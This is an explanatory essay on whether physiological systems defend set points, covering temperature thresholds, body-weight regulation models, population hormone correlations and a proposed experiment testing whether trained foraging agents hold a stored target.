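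They argue that the drift reduces the effort the controller needs. In the running model, under a load of 14, integral control needs an effort of −4, while proportional control needs only −3.6 because it lets x rise, so more leaks away. This reduction is the same whether one says the target has moved or the variable has been pushed away from it.

Fever is different because the defended temperature changes even if the load does not. A feverish person shivers at 37 degrees in a room where a healthy person at 37 would not. The sodium controller settles at a new value only because the load has changed, and it returns to the old value when the load does. An observer can test whether the target has moved by comparing the controller's effort at the same value of the variable, under the same conditions, before and after the supposed change. A difference in effort at one value could still come from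 a change in gain, so the observer also needs measurements at other values.

### Does a defended value need a stored reference?

In the original model of temperature regulation, one controller in the hypothalamus compared the temperature there with a reference signal. Some neurons in that region keep firing at the same rate when their temperature changes, and researchers thought these might supply the reference. Mitchell and colleagues report that most specialists now reject both the single controller and the need for a reference signal. Floats and valves can hold the level in their water tank without a reference signal.

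Physiologists disagree about whether to keep the term "set point". Mitchell and colleagues report that Ramsay and Woods reject the whole control-theory approach to physiological regulation and think terms such as "set point" and "error signal" have misled generations of scholars. Romanovsky would also drop "set point" for body temperature, but would keep the concept of feedback. In his account, each effector, such as sweating or shivering, has its own control loop and threshold. Imeri explains that responses that use little energy, such as narrowing the blood vessels in the skin, begin after a small change in temperature, and those that use more, such as shivering, begin only after a larger one. This ordering therefore doesn't require a central controller.

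Mitchell and colleagues agree that the effectors have separate controllers, but they call each effector's threshold a set point, so sweating has one and shivering has another. They argue that scientists should keep the concept even though others have confused it with an ideal temperature, a resting temperature or a signal in the brain. *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance* also accepts thresholds as set points for individual effectors, and treats the resting temperature as a balance point that emerges from all the effectors together.

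The disagreement with Romanovsky is therefore largely about words. Ramsay and Woods make a more substantial objection, supported by the nitrous oxide experiments, which Ramsay also worked on. Separate thresholds can account for the result, because repeated exposure might raise the temperature below which rats produce extra heat and lower the temperature above which they seek somewhere cooler. But if researchers can move each threshold independently to fit the data, almost any combination of responses will fit, so the explanation needs separate measurements of the thresholds.

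The threshold and gain of an effector are hard to measure because its response changes the temperature that drives it. Claus Jessen avoided this problem in goats by holding some temperatures constant while changing others. He controlled skin temperature with a water bath and spray, and used heat exchangers in the blood vessels to control trunk and brain temperatures separately. Mitchell and colleagues report that the trunk and brain contributed about equally to the control of heat production and evaporative cooling.

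We cannot tell from fever whether the body stores a reference temperature. Imeri explains fever first as a higher set point, and then as a shift in the thresholds of separate effectors, which raises the balance point. Under both explanations, the patient shivers at a normal temperature and sweats when the fever breaks. If all the thresholds shift together, a common signal is a plausible cause, and prostaglandin may be that signal. But a signal can shift thresholds without representing the new temperature, so an infected goldfish could choose warmer water without anything in its body encoding "3 degrees warmer".

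A definition of "set point" quoted in *Conscious experience and emotion* allows either an external signal or the structure of the system to determine the set point. Tests of behaviour can measure the value a system defends, how strongly each effector defends it, and whether the effectors defend the same value. They can also rule out a particular proposal about a stored reference if it predicts the wrong effort. But they cannot establish that a reference exists, because a system without one can behave identically. To look for a stored reference, researchers have to find a candidate signal inside the system and change it while leaving the variable and the load alone, which is easier in an artificial network than in a brain. If the signal is the reference, the defended value should shift by a predictable amount and the gain should stay the same.

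## Why test large and small disturbances, in both directions?

In the running model, the graph of effort against the variable is a straight line, so a disturbance of any size, up or down, gives the same estimate of the gain. Real response curves bend because every effector has a maximum output, and an effector may also do nothing until the deviation is large, or respond more strongly to a fall than to a rise. Testing one size of disturbance in one direction therefore shows only part of the curve.

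Four versions of the running model show how misleading this can be. The straight-line version has a gain of 9 everywhere. The flat-zone version produces no effort while x is between 8 and 12, and has a gain of 9 outside that range. Physiologists use the term "zone of indifference" for a range where deviations prompt little or no corrective effort. The lopsided version has a gain of 9 when x is below 10 and a gain of 1 when x is above 10. The limited version has a gain of 9 in both directions, but its effort cannot exceed 4.5 units. The table shows how far x moves from 10 when the load, which starts at 10, changes by 1 or by 10.

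| Response curve | Load falls by 10 | Load falls by 1 | Load rises by 1 | Load rises by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | −10 | −1 | +1 | +10 |
| Straight line | −1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1 |
| Flat zone | −2.8 | −1 | +1 | +2.8 |
| Lopsided | −1 | −0.1 | +0.5 | +5 |
| Limited effort | −5.5 | −0.1 | +0.1 | +5.5 |

With a flat zone, a small push moves x exactly as far as it would without regulation, so an observer who tested only small pushes would conclude that nothing regulates x. A large push moves x by 2.8, as it would under a linear controller with a gain of about 2.6. An observer who tested only the large push would therefore mistake a strong controller with no target at 10 for a weak one with a target of 10.

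When effort is limited, a small push gives the correct estimate of the gain, 9, but a large push gives an estimate of about 0.8, even though the system is working at its limit. The lopsided system looks weak if the observer only raises the load, and looks the same as the straight-line system if the observer only lowers it.

The starting point also matters. Suppose the flat-zone system has a load of 11.9 and therefore rests at 11.9, just inside its upper edge. Raising the load by 1 moves x by only 0.19, while lowering it by 1 moves x by the full 1. The system therefore seems to resist only increases, even though its curve is symmetrical.

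### Limits and flat zones in animals

A defended weight can still rise when an effector reaches its limit. In *Protection against overfeeding-induced weight gain is preserved in obesity* (Lund and colleagues, 2024), researchers pumped liquid food into mice's stomachs for two weeks, giving them 50% more energy than they needed. From the fifth day the mice ate nothing voluntarily, but they still gained about 28% in weight. Voluntary eating, the effector here, could fall no further, so the weight gain alone does not show that their defence was weak.

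After the pumping stopped, the mice kept eating less than usual for several days and returned to their original weight within a week. This later low intake is the better evidence that they were responding to their weight gain, because during the pumping a stomach full of liquid food could have suppressed eating by itself.

Flat zones occur in the control of body temperature. Shivering and sweating have separate thresholds, so there can be a range of temperatures, which engineers call a dead band, in which an animal does neither. Mitchell and colleagues add that an effector's response curve is probably S-shaped, although researchers often cannot distinguish it statistically from a straight line over the usual range of body temperatures.

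In many mammals, experimenters can set off shivering, panting and similar responses by changing the temperature of the hypothalamus by a few tenths of a degree, and a change of about one degree can produce the full range of these responses. Yet in freely moving pigs, the hypothalamus often drifted by a whole degree without any apparent response. Mitchell and colleagues call this an anomaly. A physiologist first pointed it out in 1966, and nobody has yet explained it.

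A zone of indifference one degree wide would explain the pigs' lack of response but not the results of the experiments. Perhaps the pigs were regulating a combination of temperatures from around the body, which the drift in brain temperature hardly changed. This is plausible because in an experiment on the lizard *Sauromalus ater*, warming the hypothalamus with an implanted probe made the animal pant only when the rest of its body core was above 38 degrees. The pigs' lack of response therefore doesn't establish that they would tolerate a one-degree change throughout the body.

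### A range with two limits

The dual-intervention point model applies the idea of a flat zone to body weight. David Levitsky proposed it in 2002 and John Speakman developed it further. In this model, the body resists weight loss below a lower limit and weight gain above an upper one. Between the limits, weight is a settling point that depends on food, activity and habits.

Speakman and colleagues distinguish their model from a set point with some tolerance, like that of a thermostat, which lets the temperature vary a little before it switches the heater on or off. They argue that a tolerance band is narrow and surrounds a target, whereas their model has no target between the limits. They also suggest that the body regulates the two limits independently, so the gap between them could be wide and differ from person to person.

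They explain the limits by evolution. Animals that are too thin risk starvation, and those that are too fat are easier prey. About two million years ago, human ancestors began to protect themselves with weapons, fire and larger groups, so being heavy became less dangerous. In some people, random mutations could then raise the upper limit, and natural selection would no longer remove those mutations. The lower limit stayed where it was because starvation remained a threat. This history is hard to check, but the model's predictions about how people respond to fasting and overfeeding do not depend on it.

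Researchers usually express these limits as body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. A BMI of 30 or more counts as obesity. According to *Body weight regulation models in humans* (Fernández-Verdejo, Ravussin and Galgani, 2025), the lower limit should be near a BMI of 20. Someone 1.75 metres tall whose upper limit is 30 or more could therefore gain about 30 kilograms, going from a BMI of 20 to 30, without their body resisting.

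Under the set-point model, the body should have resisted this gain. Its supporters explain obesity by supposing that the brain becomes resistant to leptin, the hormone that signals how much fat the body has. In one trial, injections raised leptin to 19 times the level in people on a placebo, but weight loss was at best moderate and varied greatly. This result fits both leptin resistance and the dual-intervention point model, in which a signal other than leptin enforces the upper limit.

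### What fasting should reveal

Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues propose to distinguish the models by comparing people who start at different weights. If everyone has a set point, losing energy should provoke an equally strong response whatever a person weighs. If the body has two limits, very lean people should respond sooner, more strongly or both, because they are much closer to the lower limit than people with obesity.

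Researchers could have both groups fast for one or two days, then let them eat freely and measure how quickly and completely they make up the missing energy. Healthy people who are naturally underweight would be the most suitable lean volunteers.

Giving both groups the same disturbance is difficult. Heavier people burn more energy, so they lose more during a fast of the same length. Lean people lose more lean tissue and less fat per kilogram of weight lost, so the same weight loss is a smaller disturbance for them if fat is the controlled variable. The length of the fast also matters, because a day without food uses up much of the body's stored carbohydrate but only a small part of its fat, and a response to lost fat might take weeks to appear.

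Appealing food can also hide the response. Unlu and colleagues (2024), in *Impaired metabolic flexibility to fasting is associated with increased ad libitum energy intake*, studied 44 volunteers who twice spent 24 hours in a chamber that measured their energy use, once eating as much energy as they burned and once fasting. For 24 hours after each stay, they could eat whatever they wanted from vending machines with 40 foods. They ate as much after the day of normal eating as after the fast.

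Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues think that the tempting food masked the response, and they recommend bland food for such tests. If vending-machine food makes people eat nearly as much as they can on any day, they can't eat much more after a fast. However, the volunteers had an average BMI of 31.7, so the dual-intervention point model predicts a weak response from many of them even with bland food. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the response was masked or absent.

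Within the group, people whose bodies cut back less on burning carbohydrate during the fast ate more afterwards, which hints at regulation. The correlation was 0.40, so this difference accounts for about 16% of the variation in how much they ate. Over a single day, people may respond more to their carbohydrate stores than to their fat.

The evidence from hormones and metabolites is mixed. After a 22-hour fast, leptin falls by a larger percentage in lean people than in people with obesity, which Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues count in favour of the dual-intervention point model. But fatty acids and ketones in the blood also rise more in lean people, and experiments suggest that both suppress appetite. That would weaken the drive to eat in lean people, who should show it most strongly if the model is right. Researchers would still need to measure how much people eat.

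### What overfeeding should reveal

The dual-intervention point model predicts that people resist overfeeding only when their weight passes an upper limit, so their response depends on how close to that limit they start. Where food is limited, most people are far below their limits and nobody should resist. In a somewhat richer environment, only people with low upper limits should resist. Where rich food is everywhere, people will already have gained weight until they approached their limits, so lean and heavy people should resist about equally.

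The set-point model makes no clear prediction about this comparison, because leptin resistance might weaken the response in people with obesity, or overfeeding might raise leptin enough to overcome the resistance.

Several British and American studies from the 1980s and 1990s found that lean and heavy people responded similarly to overfeeding. In *Deliberate overfeeding in women and men* (Forbes and colleagues, 1986), for example, neither initial weight nor initial body fat explained the differences in people's responses. But in an Edinburgh study published in 1963, lean people gained less than people with obesity on a similar surplus.

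Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues suggest that Edinburgh in the 1950s had a moderately rich food environment, while the later studies took place in very rich ones. They acknowledge that this is speculative. The Edinburgh paper's title refers to only two women with obesity, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The explanation also relies on descriptions of the environments that were chosen to fit the results. Until researchers can measure how strongly an environment encourages weight gain, the dual-intervention point model can accommodate either finding.

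Researchers can also look for resistance by following people after overfeeding ends. In *Metabolic response to experimental overfeeding in lean and overweight healthy volunteers* (1992), Diaz, Prentice and colleagues gave six lean and three overweight men 50% more energy than they needed for six weeks. The men gained 7.6 kilograms on average. For the next six weeks they ate what they liked, and the researchers weighed them without telling them the result. Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues report that participants lost an average of 55% of the gain in this period, which would be about 4.2 kilograms.

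Part of this loss was probably passive, because a heavier body burns more energy. In the calorimeter, the overfed men burned 1.8 megajoules a day more than before, or about 0.24 megajoules a day for each kilogram gained. If this relationship continued to hold, and each kilogram lost released 26 megajoules, roughly the energy it should have taken to gain, returning to their usual diet would have removed a little under a third of the gain in six weeks.

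The larger loss suggests that the men also ate less than usual. But some of the weight may have been water, which contains no energy, and Diaz and colleagues did not record what the men ate during those weeks. The 55% figure is therefore only weak evidence of active regulation.

In *Energy expenditure and subsequent nutrient intakes in overfed young men* (Roberts and colleagues, 1990), seven men overate by about 1,000 kcal a day for three weeks. Their bodies stored 85 to 90% of the surplus, so burning more energy cancelled at most about 15% of the disturbance. Their energy expenditure rose about as much as one would expect from a larger body and more food, which gave no sign of active resistance. But when researchers decide how much people eat, they block what may be the most important effector, because people who lose their appetite still have to finish their meals.

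### Why is it so hard to lose 5%?

People with obesity often struggle to lose even 5% of their weight, which is a serious objection to the dual-intervention point model. For someone 1.75 metres tall with a BMI of 30, 5% is less than 5 kilograms. That person would still be far above a lower limit near a BMI of 20, so under the model the body should not resist. Yet in some trials, dieters become hungrier and their energy expenditure falls by more than their smaller size explains.

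Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues reply that hunger may come partly from knowing that one is dieting. They cite a study in which people ate as much as they liked of a diet low in ultra-processed food and lost about 2% of their weight in two weeks, without any apparent change in appetite.

This reply is only partly convincing. A 2% loss is a small disturbance, and knowing about a diet does not obviously explain a fall in energy expenditure. Such knowledge also cannot explain the rise in appetite calculated for patients on canagliflozin, who did not know whether they were taking the drug.

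A better defense of the model uses the arithmetic of the flat zone. In the table's flat-zone system, a load of 20 holds x at 12.8, slightly above the upper edge at 12, and an effort of −7.2 keeps it from going higher. If the load falls to 15, x drops only to 12.3, because the effort also shrinks, to −2.7. Someone whose weight had been pushed up against the upper limit by a rich food environment would be in a similar position. As they lost weight, their appetite would become less suppressed, and they could experience this as growing hunger even though they were still far above the lower limit.

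If this is right, the resistance should stop once weight falls clearly below the upper limit. In the flat-zone system, reducing the load further, from 12 to 8, moves x by the full 4 units. Researchers could look for a similar change in people who lose a lot of weight.

A 1995 study that Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues discuss makes such a change look less likely, at least for energy expenditure. Researchers measured 18 people with obesity and 23 who had never been obese, at their usual weight and again after they had lost 10 to 20% of it. Daily energy expenditure fell by 8 kcal per kilogram of fat-free mass in the people with obesity and by 6 kcal per kilogram in those who had never been obese. Dividing by fat-free mass largely accounts for the loss of lean tissue.

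The people with obesity therefore cut their energy use at least as much as the others, although they were presumably much further from any lower limit. We would expect this if the body defends a set point. But the comparison group was not especially thin, and the measurements do not show whether the two groups' appetites changed equally.

### Does a lopsided response reveal a set point?

The 1995 study is slight evidence that the body resists weight gain more strongly than weight loss, although researchers often assume the opposite. The people who had never been obese burned 9 kcal more a day per kilogram of fat-free mass when they kept their weight 10% above its usual level, and 6 kcal less after losing weight. In the people with obesity, the change was 8 kcal in both directions.

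This is weak evidence of an asymmetry. The rise of 9 kcal had a standard deviation of 7, so individuals differed widely, and Fernández-Verdejo and colleagues note that the study reported no formal comparison of gain with loss. The energy needed to gain a kilogram also differs from the energy released by losing one, so gaining and losing the same percentage of body weight are not equal disturbances. Appetite might still respond more strongly to weight loss even if energy expenditure does not.

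A well-established asymmetry would not show that the body has a set point either. As Geary argued about underweight mice, feedback that strengthens as weight falls could produce the asymmetry without one. Suppose a rat settles at the weight where feedback balances its drive to eat, and every doubling of weight adds one unit of feedback. If the rat rests at 400 grams, one more unit of drive makes it gain 400 grams, to 800, while one less makes it lose only 200, to 200, although the system contains no target weight.

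A response is also lopsided when the effectors work in only one direction. A room with a thermostat and a heater but no air conditioner stays near 20 degrees when it is freezing outside, but warms to 30 when it is 30 outside. The room has a target, but its response is lopsided because it has no air conditioner. A bath with an overflow pipe responds lopsidedly without any target or effector. Extra water runs out once it reaches the pipe, but nothing replaces water that leaks away.

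Repeating the test from different starting values helps to distinguish these cases. If better food moves the rat's resting weight to 600 grams, one unit of drive more or less takes it to 1,200 or 300 grams. The rise is still twice the fall, so the asymmetry has moved with the resting weight. If the body instead begins to resist at a fixed limit, the response should change at the same weight wherever the test begins. This is better evidence that the body defends a limit, provided that what the animal does changes there too. A change in weight alone isn't enough because a fixed limit can be passive, like the level at which water runs out through the overflow pipe.

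## What do differences between individuals reveal?

Most of the tests so far need an experimenter to disturb something, but people already differ in ways that act like disturbances. For example, one person's thyroid gland responds weakly to the hormone that controls it, and another person absorbs little calcium from food. Stephen Fitzgerald of the Royal Adelaide Hospital and the mathematician Nigel Bean used such differences to argue that several textbook examples of set points are not set points. Their test needs only measurements of the variable and its controlling hormone in a blood sample from each of many people.

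### The argument from thyroid hormone

The thyroid gland releases thyroxine, a hormone that affects most organs. The pituitary gland releases thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH), which makes the thyroid produce more thyroxine. Thyroxine suppresses TSH. In terms of the running model, thyroxine is the variable x and TSH is the effort u.

Suppose each person has their own set point for thyroxine. Someone with a high set point can reach it only by releasing more TSH, so people with more thyroxine should also have more TSH. Suppose instead that people's pituitaries respond alike but their thyroids differ. A weak thyroid produces less thyroxine, so the pituitary releases more TSH, but this makes up only part of the shortfall. People with more thyroxine should then have less TSH.

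If people's thyroxine levels differed because each person defended a different set point, people with more thyroxine would tend to have more TSH, the pituitary hormone that stimulates its production. Large population studies find that they tend to have less. Fitzgerald and Bean (2018), in *Population correlations do not support the existence of set points*, therefore call a person's thyroxine level an equilibrium point, meaning that it results from a balance of processes and is not a target.

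The running model can show how weak thyroids produce this pattern if we multiply the effort by b, the strength of the thyroid's response, and set d to zero, since there is very little thyroxine without TSH. With a = 1, K = 9 and a set point of 10 for everyone, a person with a normal thyroid (b = 1) rests at 9 with an effort of 9. If the thyroid responds half as strongly (b = 0.5), the person rests at 8.2 with an effort of 16.4. If it responds twice as strongly (b = 2), the person rests at 9.5 with an effort of 4.7.

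Fitzgerald and Bean (2016) worked out the general rule in *The Relationship between Population T4/TSH Set Point Data and T4/TSH Physiology*. Each person has a thyroid curve, along which thyroxine rises with TSH, and a pituitary curve, along which TSH falls as thyroxine rises. The person's levels lie where the two curves cross. If people differ only in their thyroids, their levels all lie on the same pituitary curve, and if they differ only in their pituitaries, their levels all lie on the same thyroid curve. When both differ, the slope across the population depends on which differs more and on whether the two differences are correlated.

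### Calcium, glucose and haemoglobin

In 2018, Fitzgerald and Bean applied the test to two more systems, using data other researchers had collected for other purposes. Parathyroid hormone raises calcium in the blood, so if individuals have different set points, hormone and calcium levels should correlate positively. Insulin lowers glucose, so insulin and glucose levels should correlate negatively. All ten correlations they found, across five studies, had the opposite sign to the one predicted.

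| Pair | People | Correlation | Sign predicted by set points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calcium and parathyroid hormone | 486 women | −0.195 | Positive |
| | 460 men | −0.120 | Positive |
| | 35 women before menopause | −0.353 | Positive |
| | 35 women after menopause | −0.064 (not significant) | Positive |
| | 45 men | −0.661 | Positive |
| Glucose and insulin | 148 women | 0.37 | Negative |
| | 142 men | 0.06 (not significant) | Negative |
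| | 3,640 boys | 0.39 | Negative |
| | 3,434 girls | 0.42 | Negative |
| | 3,247 adults | 0.025 | Negative |

Fitzgerald and Bean count eight of the ten as statistically significant, but the last entry is doubtful. They give it a P value of 0.0001, whereas an ordinary correlation of 0.025 in 3,247 people has a P value of about 0.16. The original study, Chen, Tsai and Chou (1999), *Correlation of fasting serum C-peptide and insulin*, used multiple regression, so the 0.025 may be a regression coefficient. Insulin did rise with glucose in that study, so the direction is probably right.

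Later calcium data are consistent with the earlier findings. In *The relative influence of serum ionized calcium and 25-hydroxyvitamin D*, Ferrone, Pepe and colleagues (2019) found a correlation of −0.223 between calcium and parathyroid hormone in 2,259 blood donors.

*Population data provide evidence against the presence of a set point* (Fitzgerald, Grote Beverborg and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The hormone erythropoietin raises it, so if people have set points for haemoglobin, the two should again be positively correlated. None of the twelve correlations, from eleven papers, was significantly positive. Many of the samples included people with anaemia, who have low haemoglobin and usually high erythropoietin, which could by itself have produced a negative correlation. The researchers therefore reanalysed a general population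 study, using only people with normal haemoglobin, and found correlations of −0.084 in 2,417 men and −0.117 in 2,592 women.

These correlations are tiny. When the researchers excluded people with various illnesses and raised the minimum haemoglobin level, the correlations shrank to −0.048 among the remaining 561 men and −0.072 among the remaining 623 women, and neither was significant. A narrower range of haemoglobin would weaken any correlation, and smaller samples would make it harder to detect, so this does not show that the negative relationship is due to hidden anaemia. But the haemoglobin data are better evidence against a clear positive correlation than for a negative one.

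### What the running model predicts

Whether these signs rule out set points depends on how good the control is. Under proportional control, x rests at (d + Kr)/(a + K), as before, and the effort that holds it there is

u = K(ar − d)/(a + K)

Suppose people share the same a and K but differ in set point r and load d, and that r and d vary independently. A higher r raises both x and u. A higher d raises x and lowers u. The covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together, is therefore

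Cov(x, u) = K[aK Var(r) − Var(d)]/(a + K)²

The correlation is positive if aK Var(r) exceeds Var(d), and negative if it is smaller. Under integral control, x equals r and u equals ar − d, so the covariance of x and u equals a Var(r), which is positive whenever set points differ.

The next table gives an example of each sign of the correlation, with a = 1 and K = 9. Both groups contain two people with a set point of 9 and two with a set point of 11. The groups differ only in the spread of their loads. A negative effort can represent less hormone than usual, since adding the same baseline to everyone would not change the correlation.

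| Group | Set point | Load | Resting value | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar loads | 9 | 8 | 8.9 | 0.9 |
| | 9 | 12 | 9.3 | −2.7 |
| | 11 | 8 | 10.7 | 2.7 |
| | 11 | 12 | 11.1 | −0.9 |
| Varied loads | 9 | 6 | 8.7 | 2.7 |
| | 9 | 14 | 9.5 | −4.5 |
| | 11 | 6 | 10.5 | 4.5 |
| | 11 | 14 | 11.3 | −2.7 |

The correlation between resting value and effort is 0.24 in the first group and −0.17 in the second. Yet differences in set point account for about 84% of the variance in resting values in the second group. A negative correlation as large as the ones for calcium can therefore occur even when resting values differ mainly because set points differ.

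Fitzgerald and Bean are right that people with higher set points must have more of the hormone on average. In the second group, average effort is 0.9 for the two people with a set point of 11 and −0.9 for the two with a set point of 9. But blood samples measure people's levels, not their set points, and the two are equal only if control is perfect. Someone with a high level may have a high set point, or a high load that the body has only partly cancelled.

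A negative correlation limits how good the control can be. With a gain of 9 and a leak of 1, the correlation is negative only if the values at which people would rest without regulation have a standard deviation more than three times that of the set points. With a gain of 99, the standard deviation must be about ten times as large. If everyone has the same set point, the correlation is −1 at any finite gain, because all the differences come from loads.

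The observed signs are therefore evidence against near-perfect control around set points that clearly differ. They are compatible with weaker control, or with good control around set points that hardly differ. Calcium loads certainly differ between people. Vitamin D helps the gut absorb calcium, and in the study of blood donors, people with less vitamin D had more parathyroid hormone. Ferrone and colleagues attribute 32.1% of the variance in the hormone to vitamin D and 18% to calcium. These seem to be shares of the variance that their factors explained, since a correlation of −0.178 with vitamin D would account for only about 3% of the total variance.

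Taking only one blood sample per person adds another difficulty. If calcium happens to be slightly high at the time, parathyroid hormone will be slightly low, even if the body later returns calcium exactly to its set point. When people's set points are very similar, these fluctuations could make the correlation between calcium and the hormone across people negative. Averaging several samples from each person would reduce this problem.

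### A heater without a thermostat

Fitzgerald and Bean explain what they mean by an equilibrium point by describing a radiator with four heating elements. The first comes on when the house is below 22 degrees, and the others below 20, 18 and 16. Suppose it is 5 degrees outside, and each element warms a well-insulated house by 16 degrees, an average house by 7 and a draughty one by 4. The houses settle at 21, 19 and 17 degrees, with one, two and three elements running, so the coolest house uses the most energy.

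If every house in a town has a thermostat, and residents choose the settings without regard to insulation or cost, warmer houses use more energy on average.

The radiator is a proportional controller that works in steps. It has no dial for a desired temperature, and Fitzgerald and Bean conclude that it has no set point. But it gives off more heat when the house cools, so in Mrosovsky's descriptive sense it defends a temperature, though weakly. Mitchell and colleagues would call the temperature at which each element comes on a set point. The blood data can be evidence against a thermostat that holds its setting almost exactly, but they cannot show whether a weaker controller stores a target, because its output could be the same either way.

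The thermostat town example also assumes that residents ignore their heating bills when they choose a temperature. If people in draughty houses set their thermostats to 17 to save money, while those in average and well-insulated houses choose 19 and 21, temperatures and energy use are the same as in the town with radiators. The correlation between them is then negative even though every thermostat works perfectly. In the model, letting r and d vary together changes the covariance under integral control to a Var(r) − Cov(r, d), which is negative if people with higher loads have sufficiently higher set points.

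Thyroid data suggest that organs are matched to each other, but not in a way that supports near-perfect control. Fitzgerald, Bean and colleagues (2022), in *Physiological linkage of thyroid and pituitary sensitivities*, studied 1,424 people from a general German population and 450 carefully screened healthy people. If thyroids and pituitaries were paired at random, they should have been able to reconstruct the thyroid's response from the scatter of hormone levels. They expected thyroxine to rise from about 10 to 20 picomoles per litre when TSH rose tenfold, but the reconstruction gave almost no rise. They concluded that people with weak thyroids tend to have pituitaries that release more TSH at any given thyroxine level.

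The model can represent such a pituitary with a higher r and such a thyroid with a lower d. Cov(r, d) is then negative, which makes the correlation under integral control more positive. Fitzgerald and colleagues also argue that a set point would require similar matching but would still produce a positive correlation.

The finding weakens Fitzgerald and Bean's 2016 conclusion that thyroids vary more than pituitaries, which assumed that the two organs are paired at random. They had based it partly on the slope across people nearly matching the slope within individuals. *Corrigendum to "The Relationship between Population T4/TSH Set Point Data"* (Fitzgerald and Bean, 2017) gives these slopes as −0.06 and −0.059. The shape of the scatter is not a sensitive test of random pairing, since the simulation in *Advances in applied homeostatic modelling* paired the organs at random and still closely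 resembled the pattern in healthy people.

### People whose set points are known to differ

Familial hypocalciuric hypercalcaemia, a rare inherited condition, shows the set-point pattern. A mutation makes the parathyroid glands less sensitive to calcium, so it takes more calcium to suppress their hormone. Patients have high blood calcium. If a high calcium load were the cause, parathyroid hormone should be low, but *Diseases associated with calcium-sensing receptor* reports that it is normal in 80% of cases. According to *Familial Hyperparathyroidism*, calcium almost always remains high after surgeons remove some of the parathyroid tissue, which suggests that the remaining tissue is defending the higher level.

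Milder differences seem to be common. In *Familial Hypocalciuric Hypercalcemia Type 1 and Autosomal-Dominant Hypocalcemia Type 1*, carriers of one variant of the calcium-sensor gene had calcium levels at the high end of the normal range, consistently higher than those of their relatives without the variant. *A calcium-sensing receptor allelic series and underdiagnosis of genetically driven hypocalcemia* identifies ten independent sets of common variants associated with calcium levels and finds that rarer variants tend to lower calcium more.

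Set points for calcium, in the descriptive sense, therefore differ between people. Fitzgerald and Bean can describe the same facts as differences in the curve relating the hormone to calcium, and can say that their account allows for such differences. The negative correlation in the general population then means that these differences are too small, relative to differences in load, to determine its sign.

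### What defenders of set points reply

The published replies mostly rely on other evidence. Fitzgerald, Falhammar and Hoermann (2024) disputed the advice that TSH is the best blood test of thyroid function in a letter to the journal *Thyroid*. Andersen and Andersen (2024), in *Response to Fitzgerald et al*, answered that an individual's thyroid hormones vary over a range only about half as wide as the population's, and took this as evidence that people regulate them around slightly different set points. They also cited a twin study that reported a genetic influence on these set points. They did not discuss the sign of the correlation.

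Narrow variation within a person is weak evidence for a set point. *Redefinition of Successful Treatment of Patients With Hypothyroidism* points out that other quantities also vary less within people than between them, although nobody believes those quantities have set points. Lakes with different outlets would show the same pattern, because each would stay near its own level. *Hematologic setpoints are a stable and patient-specific deep phenotype* calls people's usual blood counts "setpoints" because they stay stable for decades. One patient's white-cell count stayed mostly between 4.5 and 8.1 thousand per microlitre for 20 years, while the hospital's normal range was 4.5 to 11.0. This shows that the patient had a characteristic level, but not that the body defended it.

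A more serious objection is that thyroxine may be the wrong variable. The body converts much of its thyroxine into triiodothyronine (T3), which is more active. Hoermann, Pekker and colleagues (2022), in *Principles of Endocrine Regulation*, argue that population studies are poorly suited to identifying the mechanisms of thyroid regulation, because several mechanisms jointly determine hormone levels. In their mathematical model, T3 stays constant when the thyroid's capacity to make thyroxine changes. A person with four times the capacity would have twice as much thyroxine and half as much TSH. Across people who differed only in this capacity, thyroxine and TSH would therefore be negatively correlated, even though the body controlled T3 perfectly.

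The model shows only that this is possible. T3 stays constant as the thyroid's capacity varies only if two influences on TSH add rather than multiply, and Hoermann and colleagues know of no experiment that settles which they do. T3 is also negatively correlated with TSH in population data, though less strongly than thyroxine is. That counts against perfect control of T3 around set points that vary independently of the thyroid's capacity.

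### Applying the test to other systems

The same comparison works for any set of similar systems if an observer can measure both the variable and the effort. The systems could be houses on one street, or AI agents trained in the same way from different random starting values.

However, a correlation of either sign can mislead. In a street of identical houses whose heaters run at constant but different powers, the houses with stronger heaters are warmer, so the correlation is positive even though nothing regulates their temperature. A negative correlation is better evidence of regulation, because we would expect one if effort increases when the variable falls, but it could also arise from feedforward, in which effort responds to the load rather than to the variable.

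We would learn little from testing every copy of an agent in the same environment. When x is at rest in the running model, u = ax − d. If a and d are the same for every copy, copies with higher x must have higher u, so the correlation between x and u is exactly 1 whether or not any copy has a target. The loads therefore have to differ between copies. With agents, unlike patients, experimenters can assign the loads at random, which makes them independent of the targets.

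Testing each copy under more than one load is better still. The varied-loads group in the table can represent two copies, each tested under loads of 6 and 14. The first copy's effort falls from 2.7 to −4.5 as x rises from 8.7 to 9.5, which gives a gain of 9 and a set point of 9. The second copy's effort falls from 4.5 to −2.7 as x rises from 10.5 to 11.3, so it has the same gain but a set point of 11. The correlation across all four observations is negative, but comparing observations within each copy shows that the set points differ. This calculation assumes that effort changes linearly with x and that the copies respond to x, not directly to the load.

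Testing each copy repeatedly also requires far fewer copies. If experimenters tested each copy only once and the true correlation were −0.17, they would need roughly 260 copies for an 80% chance of detecting it. With several loads per copy, a few dozen copies could show how widely the set points vary. The shared training probably determines the set point if the values cluster closely, but scattered values mean that it depends partly on the random start, so a result from one copy may not hold for another.

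## How can the tests be run on a trained agent?

Unlike physiologists, researchers who study a simulated agent can give every copy the same disturbance, read the variable without error and start again if something goes wrong. They can also freeze the agent's weights, the numbers in its network that training adjusts. A frozen agent still reacts to what it observes but no longer learns from rewards.

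The two-forager experiment below is a proposal. Its figures are predictions from a simple model, not results.

### Two foragers with the same energy store

Each agent has an energy store that leaks 10% of its contents a day. Every day 30 food items appear, one at each distance from 1 to 30 steps from the agent's nest. Fetching an item adds 0.1 units to the store, and the agent has time to fetch all 30. It observes its store and the walking distance to each item, but not the leak.

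Agent A earns reward for keeping its store close to 10. Agent B earns reward for the food it eats, minus a penalty for every step it walks. The researchers adjust this penalty until only items within 10 steps are worth fetching. B then collects ten items a day, which add 1 unit to its store. The store levels out at 10 because at that level it also leaks 1 unit a day. Once A's store has reached 10, A also collects 1 unit a day, so an observer who watched the agents only in training could not tell them apart.

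The predictions depend on what A has learned. Suppose it collects 1 unit a day when its store is at 10, 0.9 units more for each unit the store is below 10, and 0.9 units less for each unit above. It can't collect less than 0 or more than the 3 units available. This is proportional control, with the same ratio of gain to leak as in the running model.

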